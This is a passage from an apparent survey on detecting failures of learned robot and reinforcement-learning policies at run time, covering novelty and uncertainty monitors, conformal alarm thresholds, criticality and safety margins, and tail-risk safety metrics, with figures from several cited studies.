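A monitor that detected novelty perfectly would have caught 215 of the 216 failures, but it would also have raised false alarms on 285 of the 384 successes. These figures depend on the share of episodes that are novel. If only one episode in ten were novel and the failure rates within novel and familiar episodes stayed the same, the same monitor would have a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 94%.

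Whether to treat every novel episode as a failure also depends on how bad a handover is compared with a failure. The arm failed in 43% of novel episodes and 1% of familiar ones. With the dispatcher's threshold of 2%, a person should take over in all novel episodes and no familiar ones. If a handover were half as bad as a failure, the threshold would be 50%, and letting the arm continue would be better on average, even in novel episodes.

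Whether an episode counts as a success also depends on the standard used. Haider and colleagues separately counted episodes in which the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 cm onto the table. With a box 20 times heavier than in training, the arm reached its target in 82 episodes but dropped the box in 30, so at least 12 of the episodes that reached the target also included a drop.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* shows that policies can fail in familiar conditions and succeed in novel ones. Two robots that had to close a box failed in 9% of runs under familiar conditions, and no check of those conditions could have predicted these failures. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the robots succeeded in 41% of runs, but three detectors that compared camera images with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every one of these successes.

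A run that begins under familiar conditions can also become unfamiliar. If a robot drops a block, its camera shows a scene that no successful run contains. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, average novelty scores were higher for failures under familiar conditions than for successes under novel ones. Computing the score throughout a run can therefore detect failures that a check before the run would miss, although the failure may already have begun by the time the score rises.

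### Falling back to a simple rule

Rotman and colleagues tested whether acting on these signals helps. They used Pensieve, a reinforcement-learning policy that chooses the picture quality of each roughly four-second segment of a streamed video. If the quality is too high for the connection, the video stalls. When a monitor raised an alarm, a simple rule took over and chose the quality based on how much video the player had already stored.

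The researchers used six collections of network speeds, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four generated at random. They trained a Pensieve policy on each collection and tested it on all six. Pensieve beat the simple rule in all 6 pairs where the training and test collections matched. In the 30 mismatched pairs, it usually did worse than the rule and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

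The researchers compared three monitors: a novelty detector based on recent network speeds, disagreement among five policies, and disagreement among five value estimates. To avoid reacting to a single odd reading, the monitors handed over only after repeated alarms. The novelty detector required three in a row. The researchers set the thresholds so that all three monitors did equally well in the matched pairs. There, the monitors did better than the rule but worse than Pensieve alone, because protection involves some needless handovers.

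In the mismatched pairs, every monitor improved the worst, average and median results. The novelty detector had the best average and the best worst case, while disagreement among value estimates gave the highest single result. Disagreement among policies had a lower average than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five policies had learned different but equally good ways of acting. Such policies disagree even under familiar conditions, so the threshold had to be high, and the monitor then missed real problems. Eilers and colleagues found the same problem on the grid. The policy ensemble also took much longer to train, at about eight hours per policy, compared with under eight seconds for the novelty detector.

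The task helped the monitors because Pensieve performed badly under most unfamiliar conditions and the rule could take over at any time. A few seconds of poor video before an alarm did little harm.

### Warning in time

A robot arm that is about to drop a box leaves less time to react. Haider and colleagues tested three novelty detectors. The first measured the distance from the current state to the nearest state in 100 normal episodes. The second measured the error of a network that predicts the next several states. The third, PEDM, measured the error of a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

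By the usual measure, all three did well. Their average AUROC, here the probability that a step from a changed environment scores higher than a step from the normal one, was 0.89–0.90. The researchers then asked whether the alarms came early enough. They set each threshold so that 99% of normal steps stayed below it. For every episode with a drop, they restored the starting conditions and replayed the episode, freezing the arm earlier and earlier until the drop no longer happened. An alarm counted as correct only if it came before the last moment at which freezing would have helped. The table shows the results for PEDM, the best of the three:

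| Condition | Failed | Dropped the box | AUROC for novelty | Drops caught in time | False alarms in episodes without a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 86 | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 18 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 44 | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near table edge | 11 | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 56 | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

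The heavy box shows why some warnings come late. The detectors received the positions and movements of the arm and the box, but not the box's weight, so nothing looked unusual until the arm tried to lift the box. With the moving box, the fallback was part of the problem, because freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops.

At these rates, PEDM would have prevented 122 of 198 drops, but it would also have stopped 227 of the 302 episodes without a drop. It would have made the arm safer, but mainly by stopping it almost every time conditions changed. There would have been nearly two needless stops for each prevented drop, which is worthwhile if a drop breaks something expensive.

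The novelty score contained some information about risk. The three conditions with the most failures were also the three that PEDM recognized most easily, though with only five conditions this could be a coincidence. Within a condition, however, the alarm did little to predict which episodes would end in a drop. With the sphere, for example, it sounded in time for 81% of the drops but also in 98% of the episodes without one.

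### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Haider and colleagues set a limit for single steps, but an episode has many steps, so even a normal one has many chances to cross the limit. Conformal prediction, which the SAFE monitor in the previous section also uses, can limit false alarms over a whole run.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies novelty detection in a monitor called FAIL-Detect. The policies it monitors learn from human demonstrations, but the monitor needs only successful runs, which a reinforcement-learning policy can also supply. Leaving out failures is important because a reinforcement-learning policy fails many times during training, and a novelty detector trained on all of that experience could treat common failures as normal.

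FAIL-Detect turns each step into a single score. One option is the distillation error, computed from the observation and the planned actions together. Another, introduced in the paper, uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into numbers that follow a bell curve around zero. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce numbers far from zero, so the score is the sum of their squares.

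The threshold comes from a separate set of successful runs, in five steps:

1. Divide these runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, calculate the average score μ(t) at each time step t, and a width s(t) that can be larger at times when the scores vary more.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest excess over the average, D = maxₜ [score(t) − μ(t)] / s(t).
4. Choose h so that a share 1 − α of these values of D are no larger than h.
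5. Raise an alarm in a new run if its score at any time t exceeds μ(t) + h × s(t).

Suppose the second group contains 19 runs and h is the largest of their values. A new successful run adds a twentieth value. If all 20 runs are of the same kind, each is equally likely to have the largest value, so the new run crosses the threshold with probability at most 1 in 20, or 5%. With fewer than 19 runs in the second group, no threshold set this way can guarantee 5%.

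This guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs. A device that ignored the robot and raised an alarm on a random 5% of runs would satisfy it. The guarantee therefore doesn't provide the failure probability required by the rule for when to let a policy act. To find out how often runs without an alarm fail, the evaluator still needs some failed runs. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of runs the evaluator might have collected, so the false-alarm rate for one particular threshold may be higher.

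Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, with and without shifting the camera 10 cm during the run, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot. When the best score was picked for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy an evaluator can expect, because the evaluator has to choose a score before knowing which will work best.

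On the real robot, the guarantee stopped applying when conditions changed so that the robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled or clean up a spill with a towel of a new colour. Even its successful runs were often slow or jerky, and thresholds set using normal runs sometimes flagged nearly all of these successes as failures. Thresholds based on successes under the new conditions worked better, but someone must first notice the change and collect those successes. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

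### Requiring two signs at once

If novelty alone causes too many false alarms, a monitor can require a second sign of trouble before raising an alarm. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, requires both unfamiliar observations and scattered actions.

For novelty, it applies distillation to the policy's internal representation of what the robot observes, so changes that the policy's own image processing filters out have less effect. For the actions, it asks the policy for a batch of alternative plans from the same observation, each covering the next k steps. It then adds up the entropy of the sampled actions for each step:

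action-chunk entropy = Ê₀ + Ê₁ + … + Êₖ₋₁,

where Êᵢ is the estimated entropy of the actions planned for i steps ahead. To estimate it, the method sorts the sampled actions into bins and measures how evenly they fill them.

Entropy is a better measure of uncertainty than variance when several actions are equally good. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the far left (0) or the far right (1), and half of its plans choose each side. The variance of the positions is 0.25. If the robot doesn't know where to go and its plans are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is only 0.08, so variance wrongly rates the robot with two clear options as more uncertain. With ten bins, the entropy is 1 bit for two clear options and 3.3 bits for evenly spread plans. Entropy reduces the problem that Eilers and colleagues found but doesn't remove it, because a robot with two good options still scores 1 bit,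 while a robot with one good option scores zero.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps. Using only the latest step caused many false alarms. Adding up scores over the whole run detected failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Predictors that track elapsed time have the same weakness.

The researchers tested it on three simulated and two real tasks. Requiring both signs affected specificity most, as the first section reported, but the way of setting the thresholds also mattered:

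| Alarm requires | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Conformal, for the whole run | 72% | 84% |
| Both signs | Separate for each time step | 91% | 65% |
| Either sign | Conformal, for the whole run | 98% | 18% |
| Either sign | Separate for each time step | 100% | 5% |

The conformal guarantee also holds when both signs must cross their thresholds, because both can't cross more often than either one does. The paper's main results are an average balanced accuracy of 78%, with alarms about 30% of the way through the time allowed. But these results use a separate threshold for each step, which the guarantee does not cover because a long run has many chances to cross one of them. The guarantee also does not cover successes under novel conditions, which the tests included.

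The researchers had only ten successful runs for setting thresholds on each of the two real tasks. By the argument above, the lowest false-alarm rate that ten runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

### Checking how the policy arrived at its action

*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the steps by which a policy improves its plan, whereas the signals so far describe the policy's input or its final choice. The policy's network assigns a number called energy, E(x, z), to each possible plan x in a situation z, and is trained to give good plans high energy. The policy starts from a random plan, x₀, improves it in K small steps, each in the direction that raises the energy fastest, and carries out the resulting plan, x̂.

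Training with demonstrations also determines how much the energy should rise along the way. At a fraction τ of the distance from the random plan to the final one, the rise still to come, divided by the squared distance between those two plans, should equal a known function C(τ). In the tested version, C is 3.6 at the start, 1.6 halfway and 0 at the end. The warning score is the average departure from this pattern:

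U = (1/K) Σₖ | [E(x̂, z) − E(xₖ, z)] / ‖x̂ − x₀‖² − C(τₖ) |,

where xₖ is the plan after k steps and k runs from 0 to K − 1. If the remaining rise at the halfway point is 2.1 instead of 1.6, that step contributes 0.5 to the sum. In situations that resemble the demonstrations, the energy should rise roughly as expected. Elsewhere, training has not shaped the energy, and there is no reason for it to follow the pattern. An alarm requires the score to stay above its threshold for several plans in a row.

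Zhang and colleagues tested the score on simulated tasks under normal conditions and with seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera or a different starting position for the robot. They chose the alarm settings on a tenth of the runs and tested on the rest. Sensitivity was 77.9% and specificity was 91.5%. The AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for Diff-DAgger, an earlier method that uses a policy's training error as a warning sign. Part of this gain came from the new policy, since Diff-DAgger reached 0.89 with the same policy.

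Because these figures pool eight sets of conditions, a score might do well just by separating difficult conditions from easy ones. The new policy succeeded in 94% of runs under normal conditions but in only 39% with a changed starting position. If each set of conditions had the same number of runs, a predictor based only on the conditions would have an AUROC of about 0.73. The energy score's AUROC is far higher, so it must also separate successes from failures within a set of conditions, or at least separate easy tasks from hard ones.

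The score also helped decide when a person should step in and demonstrate a recovery. In a block-stacking task with real robots, the policy at first never succeeded. After training on 30 recoveries prompted by the alarm, it succeeded in 96.7% of trials. With a skilled operator choosing when to step in, the same policy reached 58.3%. This is good evidence that the alarms identify situations in which the policy lacks experience. But the score needs a policy built around an energy function, so it can't monitor an existing policy without retraining.

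### Different detectors for different failures

A policy that is confidently wrong, such as one that puts an object in the wrong place, may not trigger any of these alarms, because its plans are consistent and the scene may look ordinary. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore uses one detector for erratic behaviour and another for lack of progress.

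The detector for erratic behaviour is called STAC. A robot usually plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one. STAC samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old and new plans for the steps they share. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total crosses a conformal threshold. A robot that repeatedly has two good options does not necessarily trigger it, because STAC compares whole distributions of plans. If half of the old plans went left and half of the new ones do too, the distance is small. FIPER points out, however, that this total also grows with the length of the run.

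To detect lack of progress, Sentinel gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is failing. In the original tests, GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to detect that a robot has stalled.

On simulated tasks where most failures were steady, STAC caught only 44% of the failures. Together the two detectors caught 93%, but the false-alarm rate rose by seven percentage points. When a real robot pushed a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With only 10 failures, the true sensitivity of the combination could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

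Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its detectors does, whereas FIPER raises one only when both of its signs appear. The difference makes sense because FIPER's signs tend to appear together in the same failures, so requiring both removes false alarms and loses few real ones. Sentinel's detectors catch different kinds of failure, so requiring both would miss most failures of each kind. However, when either detector can raise the alarm, their false-alarm rates can add up. Two detectors with a 5% rate each may raise false alarms on up to 10% of successful runs, and every further detector adds to the total.

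Sentinel's vision-language model might even detect the CoinRun agent running past the coin, because the model's instructions can state that the task is to collect the coin. The other signals would probably miss this failure.

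## Criticality: how much a wrong action would cost

Uncertainty and novelty scores are meant to show whether a policy is likely to go wrong. Criticality measures how much it would matter if it did. In Pong, a video game version of table tennis, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can lose a point when the ball is close. A person supervising several policies could use criticality to decide which one to watch. (Traffic researchers also use the word for metrics such as time to collision, which a later section covers.)

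### Replacing actions with random ones

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment t as the expected drop in return when random actions replace the policy's next n actions:

true criticality = average return under the policy − average return with n random actions from time t.

Both returns are discounted and count only rewards from time t onward. After the n random actions, the agent follows the policy again. Each random action is equally likely to be any available action, including the one the policy would have chosen. The doughnut truck has five actions, so a random action matches the policy's choice one time in five.

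Suppose the truck would earn 400 from its current position, but averages 340 if its next two actions are random. Its criticality for n = 2 is 60. This is in units of return, so a dispatcher who knows what the returns mean can interpret it. But it is an average, so the same 60 could come from a 1-in-30 chance of losing 1,800 and no loss otherwise.

Variance, a seemingly simpler measure, can rank situations wrongly. Grushin and colleagues imagine a situation with 21 actions, where the policy's choice earns 100 and the other 20 earn −100. A random action then lowers the average return by about 190, and the variance of the returns is about 1,814. If the actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, and the policy picks the best one, a random action lowers the average return by only 100, but the variance is about 3,667.

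### Estimating it in a simulator

An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of random actions. For eight steps of the truck, there are 5⁸, or 390,625. Grushin and colleagues use a sample instead:

1. Run the policy to time t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the policy continue for h steps and record the discounted return.
3. Restore the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy continue to the same end point and record the return.
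4. Repeat step 3 with new random actions, and subtract the average from the result of step 2.

They chose h so that rewards after the cutoff would matter little. With γ = 0.99, a reward 459 steps ahead has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. They repeated step 3 at least ten times and stopped when the 95% confidence interval was within 0.2 of the estimate on either side. If the drop in return has a standard deviation of 1, this takes about 100 trials.

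The method assumes that the simulator is deterministic and that the evaluator can save and restore its state. If chance affects the outcome, the evaluator can average several runs in step 2 as well. If the simulator is deterministic but can't restore a saved state, the evaluator can restart it and replay the same actions up to time t. The method doesn't work if neither assumption holds, so it can't measure criticality for a real truck in real traffic.

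The estimate takes too long to compute while the policy is acting, even in a simulator. Data collection for two games and two training algorithms took about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

Chance makes the estimates less precise as well as slower. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) replayed 172 moments from ALFWorld, the household text game from the section on learned predictors, with a language model as the policy. At each moment, Zhang compared the model's action with four alternatives, letting the model finish the game 16 times after each of the five actions. Two independent rounds took 27,520 continuations. In the second round, only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

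### From a quick proxy to a safety margin

A proxy criticality is a score that the software can compute while the policy acts. For a policy that outputs action probabilities, Grushin and colleagues use the gap between the largest and smallest log probabilities. If the truck goes straight with probability 96% and takes each of its four other actions with probability 1%, the gap is ln(0.96) − ln(0.01) = 4.6. If all five actions are equally likely, the gap is zero. For a policy that uses Q-values, they use the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. Other researchers have used the gap between the best and the average Q-value, as *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes.

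A wrong action can do little harm even in a state with a large Q-value gap. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), the agent tended to return to its original path after one wrong action in such states, so the outcome barely changed.

Grushin and colleagues therefore measured how the proxy relates to true criticality. They took one moment from each of 1,000 episodes, choosing half at random and half to cover the range of proxy values evenly. For each moment, they estimated the true criticality of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They smoothed the results, found the 95th percentile of true criticality at each proxy value, and adjusted these percentiles so that they never fell as the proxy rose.

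Suppose this procedure gives the following 95th percentiles for the truck:

| Random actions | Proxy value 1 | Proxy value 3 | Proxy value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 150 |
| 2 | 25 | 90 | 320 |
| 4 | 60 | 210 | 600 |
| 8 | 140 | 450 | 900 |

The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which the percentile stays within the dispatcher's limit, as long as it also does for every smaller number tested. Suppose the dispatcher will accept an expected loss of 100. At a proxy value of 3, the percentile is 90 for two random actions and 210 for four, so the margin is 2. At a proxy value of 1 the margin is 4, and at 5 it is 0, because even one random action could cause a loss above the limit. Raising the limit to 250 increases the margins at proxy values of 1, 3 and 5 to 8, 4 and 1, respectively. Once the table exists, looking up a margin takes almost no time.

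At about 95% of moments with a proxy value of 3, the *average* loss from two random actions is at most 90. Because this limit applies only to the average, a particular pair of actions can still make the truck lose its whole load.

### Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested the method on Pong and on Beamrider, a game in which the player's ship shoots at enemy ships. For each game, they trained one agent with APE-X, an algorithm that learns Q-values, and one with A3C, which learns action probabilities. The Pong agents played almost perfectly, while the Beamrider agents reached an intermediate human level.

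For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action had little effect unless the proxy was above 5, but 16 random actions often did harm even at a proxy value of 1. The relationship was less regular in Pong. The A3C agent's proxy seemed too low at some important moments, and the APE-X agent sometimes lost more after 16 random actions than after 32. The random actions could disrupt this agent's play enough that it lost a second point after regaining control.

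To check the margins, the researchers calculated the percentiles from 760 moments and tested them on 200 others. Across 24 combinations of game, algorithm and number of random actions, true criticality stayed within the bound at 93–100% of the test moments, compared with the intended 95%. This overall accuracy is good, but the bounds could still be wrong at particular proxy values. By the researchers' rough calculation, each percentile depended on the equivalent of only 35–51 moments, so a bound meant to hold 95% of the time might hold only 85%. They also left out the 5% of moments with the highest proxy values, where data were sparse, so the table doesn't cover some of the moments that look most dangerous.

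They then measured the margins in 100 Beamrider episodes shortly before the agent lost its ship:

| Agent | Limit on loss | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

Four steps before the loss, the A3C agent's margins were already well below average, while the APE-X agent's were still about average and fell only in the last two steps. Four steps of an Atari game last well under a second, so a person would have had no time to take over from the APE-X agent.

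The best-known result is that the lowest 5% of safety margins contained 47% of the A3C agent's losses in Beamrider. More exactly, the proxy value just before the loss was among the highest 5% of all proxy values in 47% of cases. The figure for APE-X was 22%. A signal unrelated to losses would give 5%, so both proxies were informative about losses.

Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of the A3C agent's errors. This is optimistic, because nobody intervened in the experiment and the alarm might come too late to save the ship. The supervisor would also have to check 100 steps in a 2,000-step episode, very few of which would come just before a loss.

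These games are also small and suit the method because the simulator is deterministic, the evaluator can restore the game to any point, and there are only a few possible actions. Later studies have measured criticality on larger tasks, but the ones described below use other definitions and don't test safety margins.

### Are random actions a fair model of mistakes?

Random actions are useful because they don't require anyone to know in advance how the policy will fail. Using the action that the policy rates worst would require its ratings to be accurate. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that they may not be, so the action rated worst may be harmless and the one rated best may be the mistake.

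But real mistakes are rarely random. A truck with a faulty sensor may turn left at eight junctions in a row, whereas eight random actions partly cancel out. Random actions can therefore underestimate the harm from a systematic fault. They can also overestimate the harm from ordinary errors, because a trained truck that misjudges a junction is unlikely to turn back and forth on an open road.

Criticality also depends on how many actions the designer lists. Suppose one of the truck's five actions would lose 1,800 and the others nothing. The criticality of one random action is then 360. If the designer adds 95 harmless actions, such as different sounds for the horn, the criticality falls to 18, although the situation is just as dangerous.

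For robots, small errors may matter more than arbitrary ones. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure how much the worst small change to a robot's action would worsen the expected outcome. They train a second policy to make the robot fail by adding small disturbances to its movements. In a simulated task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, their score peaked while the gripper lined up with the handle, just before the grasp. Two scores based on Q-values, including the gap between the best and average Q-values, missed this phase.

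They tested the scores indirectly, by retraining robots to imitate demonstrations with more weight on the critical moments. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5% with their score, but fell to 46.0% with the Q-value gap. The method also worked on a real robot arm, where the state of the world can't be saved and restored. Training the disturbing policy took 50 runs for one task and 150 for another. This training still requires making a real robot fail on purpose, which may be unacceptable where failures have serious consequences.

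Another way to measure criticality is to sample the mistakes that a policy might make by chance. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that answers questions by searching the web. At each of 294 steps, they drew new actions from the model's own probabilities and measured how much the final reward varied. More than half of the steps had almost no effect on the reward, while about 10% had a large effect.

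In this study, the critical steps tended to have higher action entropy, which is the opposite of what the Atari proxy assumes. The difference comes from how criticality is defined. Suppose the truck is on a narrow bridge, where its policy always goes straight. Shen and colleagues' definition gives this step zero criticality, because resampling from the policy's own action probabilities produces the same action. The step is highly critical by Grushin and colleagues' definition, since a random action could send the truck into the river. An evaluator therefore has to choose a proxy that suits the kind of mistake being evaluated.

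### When the policy is useless

Now suppose that a truck chooses every action at random. Replacing its next actions with random ones makes no difference, so its true criticality is zero at every moment. By the definition, its safety margin is unlimited, even if the gang catches it on almost every run. Here is an invented comparison:

| Truck | Situation | Return under its policy | Return with random actions | Criticality |
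|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Quiet road | 400 | 390 | 10 |
| Skilled | Gang nearby | 300 | −600 | 900 |
| Random | Gang nearby | −900 | −900 | 0 |

The first and last rows have similar criticality, but only the skilled truck is safe. A truck that reliably drove towards the gang could have negative criticality, because random actions would improve its return. Criticality is also zero when the truck is certain to be captured whatever it does.

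Some research on critical states rules out this case by assumption. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2024) assumes that a random action is, on average, no better than the policy's own in any state. This is reasonable for most situations a trained policy encounters, but it is least certain in unfamiliar ones, where a dispatcher most needs a warning.

Even a good policy sometimes chooses an action that is no better than a random one. Just before the Beamrider agent loses its ship, for example, it may be about to make a fatal move. True criticality is then low, even though this is when help is most needed. Grushin and colleagues argue that the proxy usually stays high because the agent has learned from similar situations in which the choice of action mattered. The 47% figure is therefore evidence that the *proxy* is useful, and the figure depends on the agent being competent most of the time.

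The proxy doesn't show when a policy is bad throughout. The random truck gives every action the same probability, so its proxy is also zero. A confidently wrong truck has a high proxy value, but its lookup table is based on its own true criticality, which is near zero or negative, so the table still gives it large margins.

Comparing random actions with the best possible policy would remove the problem, but the evaluator would have to find that policy first. A simpler remedy is to report the evaluated policy's return alongside its criticality. Step 2 of the estimation procedure already records this return, which distinguishes the skilled truck on a quiet road from the truck that acts at random.

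### Where to look

The rule for when to let a policy act uses the expected loss, p × L, where p is the probability of failure and L is the loss if it fails. Criticality is closer to L than to p, because it estimates the loss from a wrong action at a given moment, not how likely the policy is to take one or whether it will succeed. An estimate of p has to come from tests, forecasts or a learned predictor.

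Criticality is more useful for deciding where to direct attention, although the evidence from larger tasks is mixed. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the decisive turn in conversations where a language model must wait for a missing software tool and then use it. They tried several actions at each turn and repeated what followed each one, to separate the action's effect from later chance. The action mattered more at the turn when the tool became available. Training the model on that turn raised its accuracy from 14% to 28%, while training it on the turn before lowered accuracy to 9.5%. They separately checked that a better action than the model's usual one existed, because a moment can be critical even if the policy already handles it perfectly.

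Zhang's replays were less encouraging. In 30 failed games, Zhang went back to the step where the model had been least confident and replaced its action with the most successful of four alternatives. Success rose by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. But the same procedure at a randomly chosen step did almost as well, and the 3.3-point difference could have been due to chance. Low confidence is only a rough proxy for criticality, but any method for choosing which steps deserve attention should have to do better than choosing at random.

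Even with a perfect measure of criticality, a dispatcher deciding which truck to watch also needs to know how likely each truck is to make a mistake. Suppose one truck has a 1% chance of a mistake that would lose 900, and another has a 20% chance of a mistake that would lose 100. Their expected losses are 9 and 20, so a dispatcher who can watch only one should choose the second, although its criticality is much lower.

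## Safety metrics that score behaviour

Criticality estimates how bad a wrong action by the policy would be. A more direct way to judge safety is to record what the policy does and score the record. This requires only a definition of an unsafe step, not access to the policy's internal signals. Suppose each second the doughnut truck spends above the speed limit is an unsafe step with a safety cost of 1.

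### Counting unsafe steps

The violation rate has two common definitions, which can rank policies differently. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of episodes with at least one unsafe action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the share of steps with any cost. Suppose two trucks each make 100 trips of 1,000 seconds. The first speeds for one second on every trip, and the second speeds for 300 seconds on only one trip. The first truck has the higher rate by episode (100%, compared with 1%) but the lower rate by step (0.1%, compared with 0.3%).

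Neither rate measures how severe the violations were. Cumulative cost, the sum of the costs in an episode, can do so if the designer makes the cost grow with the harm, for example with each km/h above the limit. But ten mild steps can have the same total as one severe step, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists the maximum violation, the largest cost at any single step.

Many benchmarks give every unsafe step a cost of 1. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) does this because graded costs require expert knowledge of each task. With a uniform cost, a scrape counts as much as a crash. Li and colleagues find the same weakness in the usual collision rate.

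### The worst episodes

Evaluators usually average the cumulative cost over many episodes, which hides how it is distributed. Suppose one policy has a cost of 10 in every episode. Another has a cost of 0 in 95 episodes out of 100 and 200 in the other five. Both average 10. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of tail risk from finance, averages only the worst episodes:

CVaR at level α = average cost of the worst share α of episodes.

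With α = 5%, the first policy scores 10 and the second 200.

The score depends on α. With α = 10%, the second policy scores only 100. A third policy that has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 100 and 0 in the rest has the same mean (10) and worst-5% average (200) as the second policy, but a worst-1% average would distinguish them. As with other rare failures, measuring the tail takes many episodes. If the second policy is run 20 times independently, there is a 36% chance that no run is costly.

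Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured tail risk on Safety Gymnasium, the benchmark from the section on testing. They trained policies with five standard algorithms that try to keep the average cost within a limit of 25. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes. On the simple robot's goal-reaching task, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but a worst-10% average of 139. The worst tenth of its episodes therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of its total cost. For TRPO-Lagrangian, which had a mean of 47 and a worst-10% average of 110, the share was less than a quarter.

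None of the policies was safe in the tail. Across three navigation tasks, the worst-10% averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, although the highest figure comes from a single training run.

A score that multiplies frequency by severity can hide the tail too. For agents built on language models, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define safety as

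1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that causes minor harm in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't mask rare disasters. Their safety score is itself an average, however, so an evaluator also needs the two numbers behind it.

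### How long and how close

Two episodes with the same total cost can also differ in how the unsafe steps are spread. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that a long stay in a forbidden region does more harm than several brief touches of its edge, which help the agent learn where the edge is. They measure the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps as a share of the episode's length, take the highest value in each batch of training episodes, and average these values over a period of training.

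This metric can also mislead, because it measures the longest unsafe run and not the total number of unsafe steps. In an episode of 100 steps, a policy that is unsafe on every second step scores 1% despite its 50 unsafe steps, while a policy with only ten unsafe steps, all in a row, scores 10%, which is worse. In a simple two-dimensional task that Eckel and colleagues built, TRPO-Lagrangian had the shortest unsafe runs of five algorithms late in training because it took the quickest way through the forbidden region. Yet its final policies had the highest average cost, 9.4 with a limit of 5.

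All of these metrics register only violations, whereas measures of distance or time to danger can also register near misses. In traffic, time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the truck is 40 metres behind a car and travelling 10 metres per second faster, the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the truck is 2 metres behind the car and both are travelling at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, even though they would crash if the car braked. An evaluator should therefore record the gap as well.

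*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) measures both closeness and violations in CartPole, the pole-balancing task. Its "risk severity" is how many degrees, on average, the pole leans beyond a 7° margin, and its unsafe-episode rate counts episodes in which the pole ever leans beyond 9°. A policy that holds the pole at 8° for 500 steps has a severity of 1° and no unsafe episode. A policy that keeps the pole within 7° except for one step at 10° has a severity of 0.006°, but its episode counts as unsafe.

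### Training and the finished policy

A robot that learns in the real world can do damage while it is learning, so researchers also measure safety during training. Safety violations during training don't matter to someone who buys a finished policy trained in a simulator. Even when the formula is the same, a metric computed during training measures the safety of the learning process, while one computed afterwards measures the safety of the finished policy.

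Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms on Safety Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty to SAC, a common algorithm that reuses past experience. SAC-LB replaces this penalty with one that rises steeply near the limit, and WCSAC penalizes the average of the worst half of costs instead of the overall average. These are the results for a task in which a robot earns reward by circling but must stay within boundaries:

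| Algorithm | Training: cost per step | Training, last third: longest unsafe run | Finished policy: mean cost | Finished policy: worst-half average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.05 | 29% | 13 | 24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 58% | 75 | 140 |
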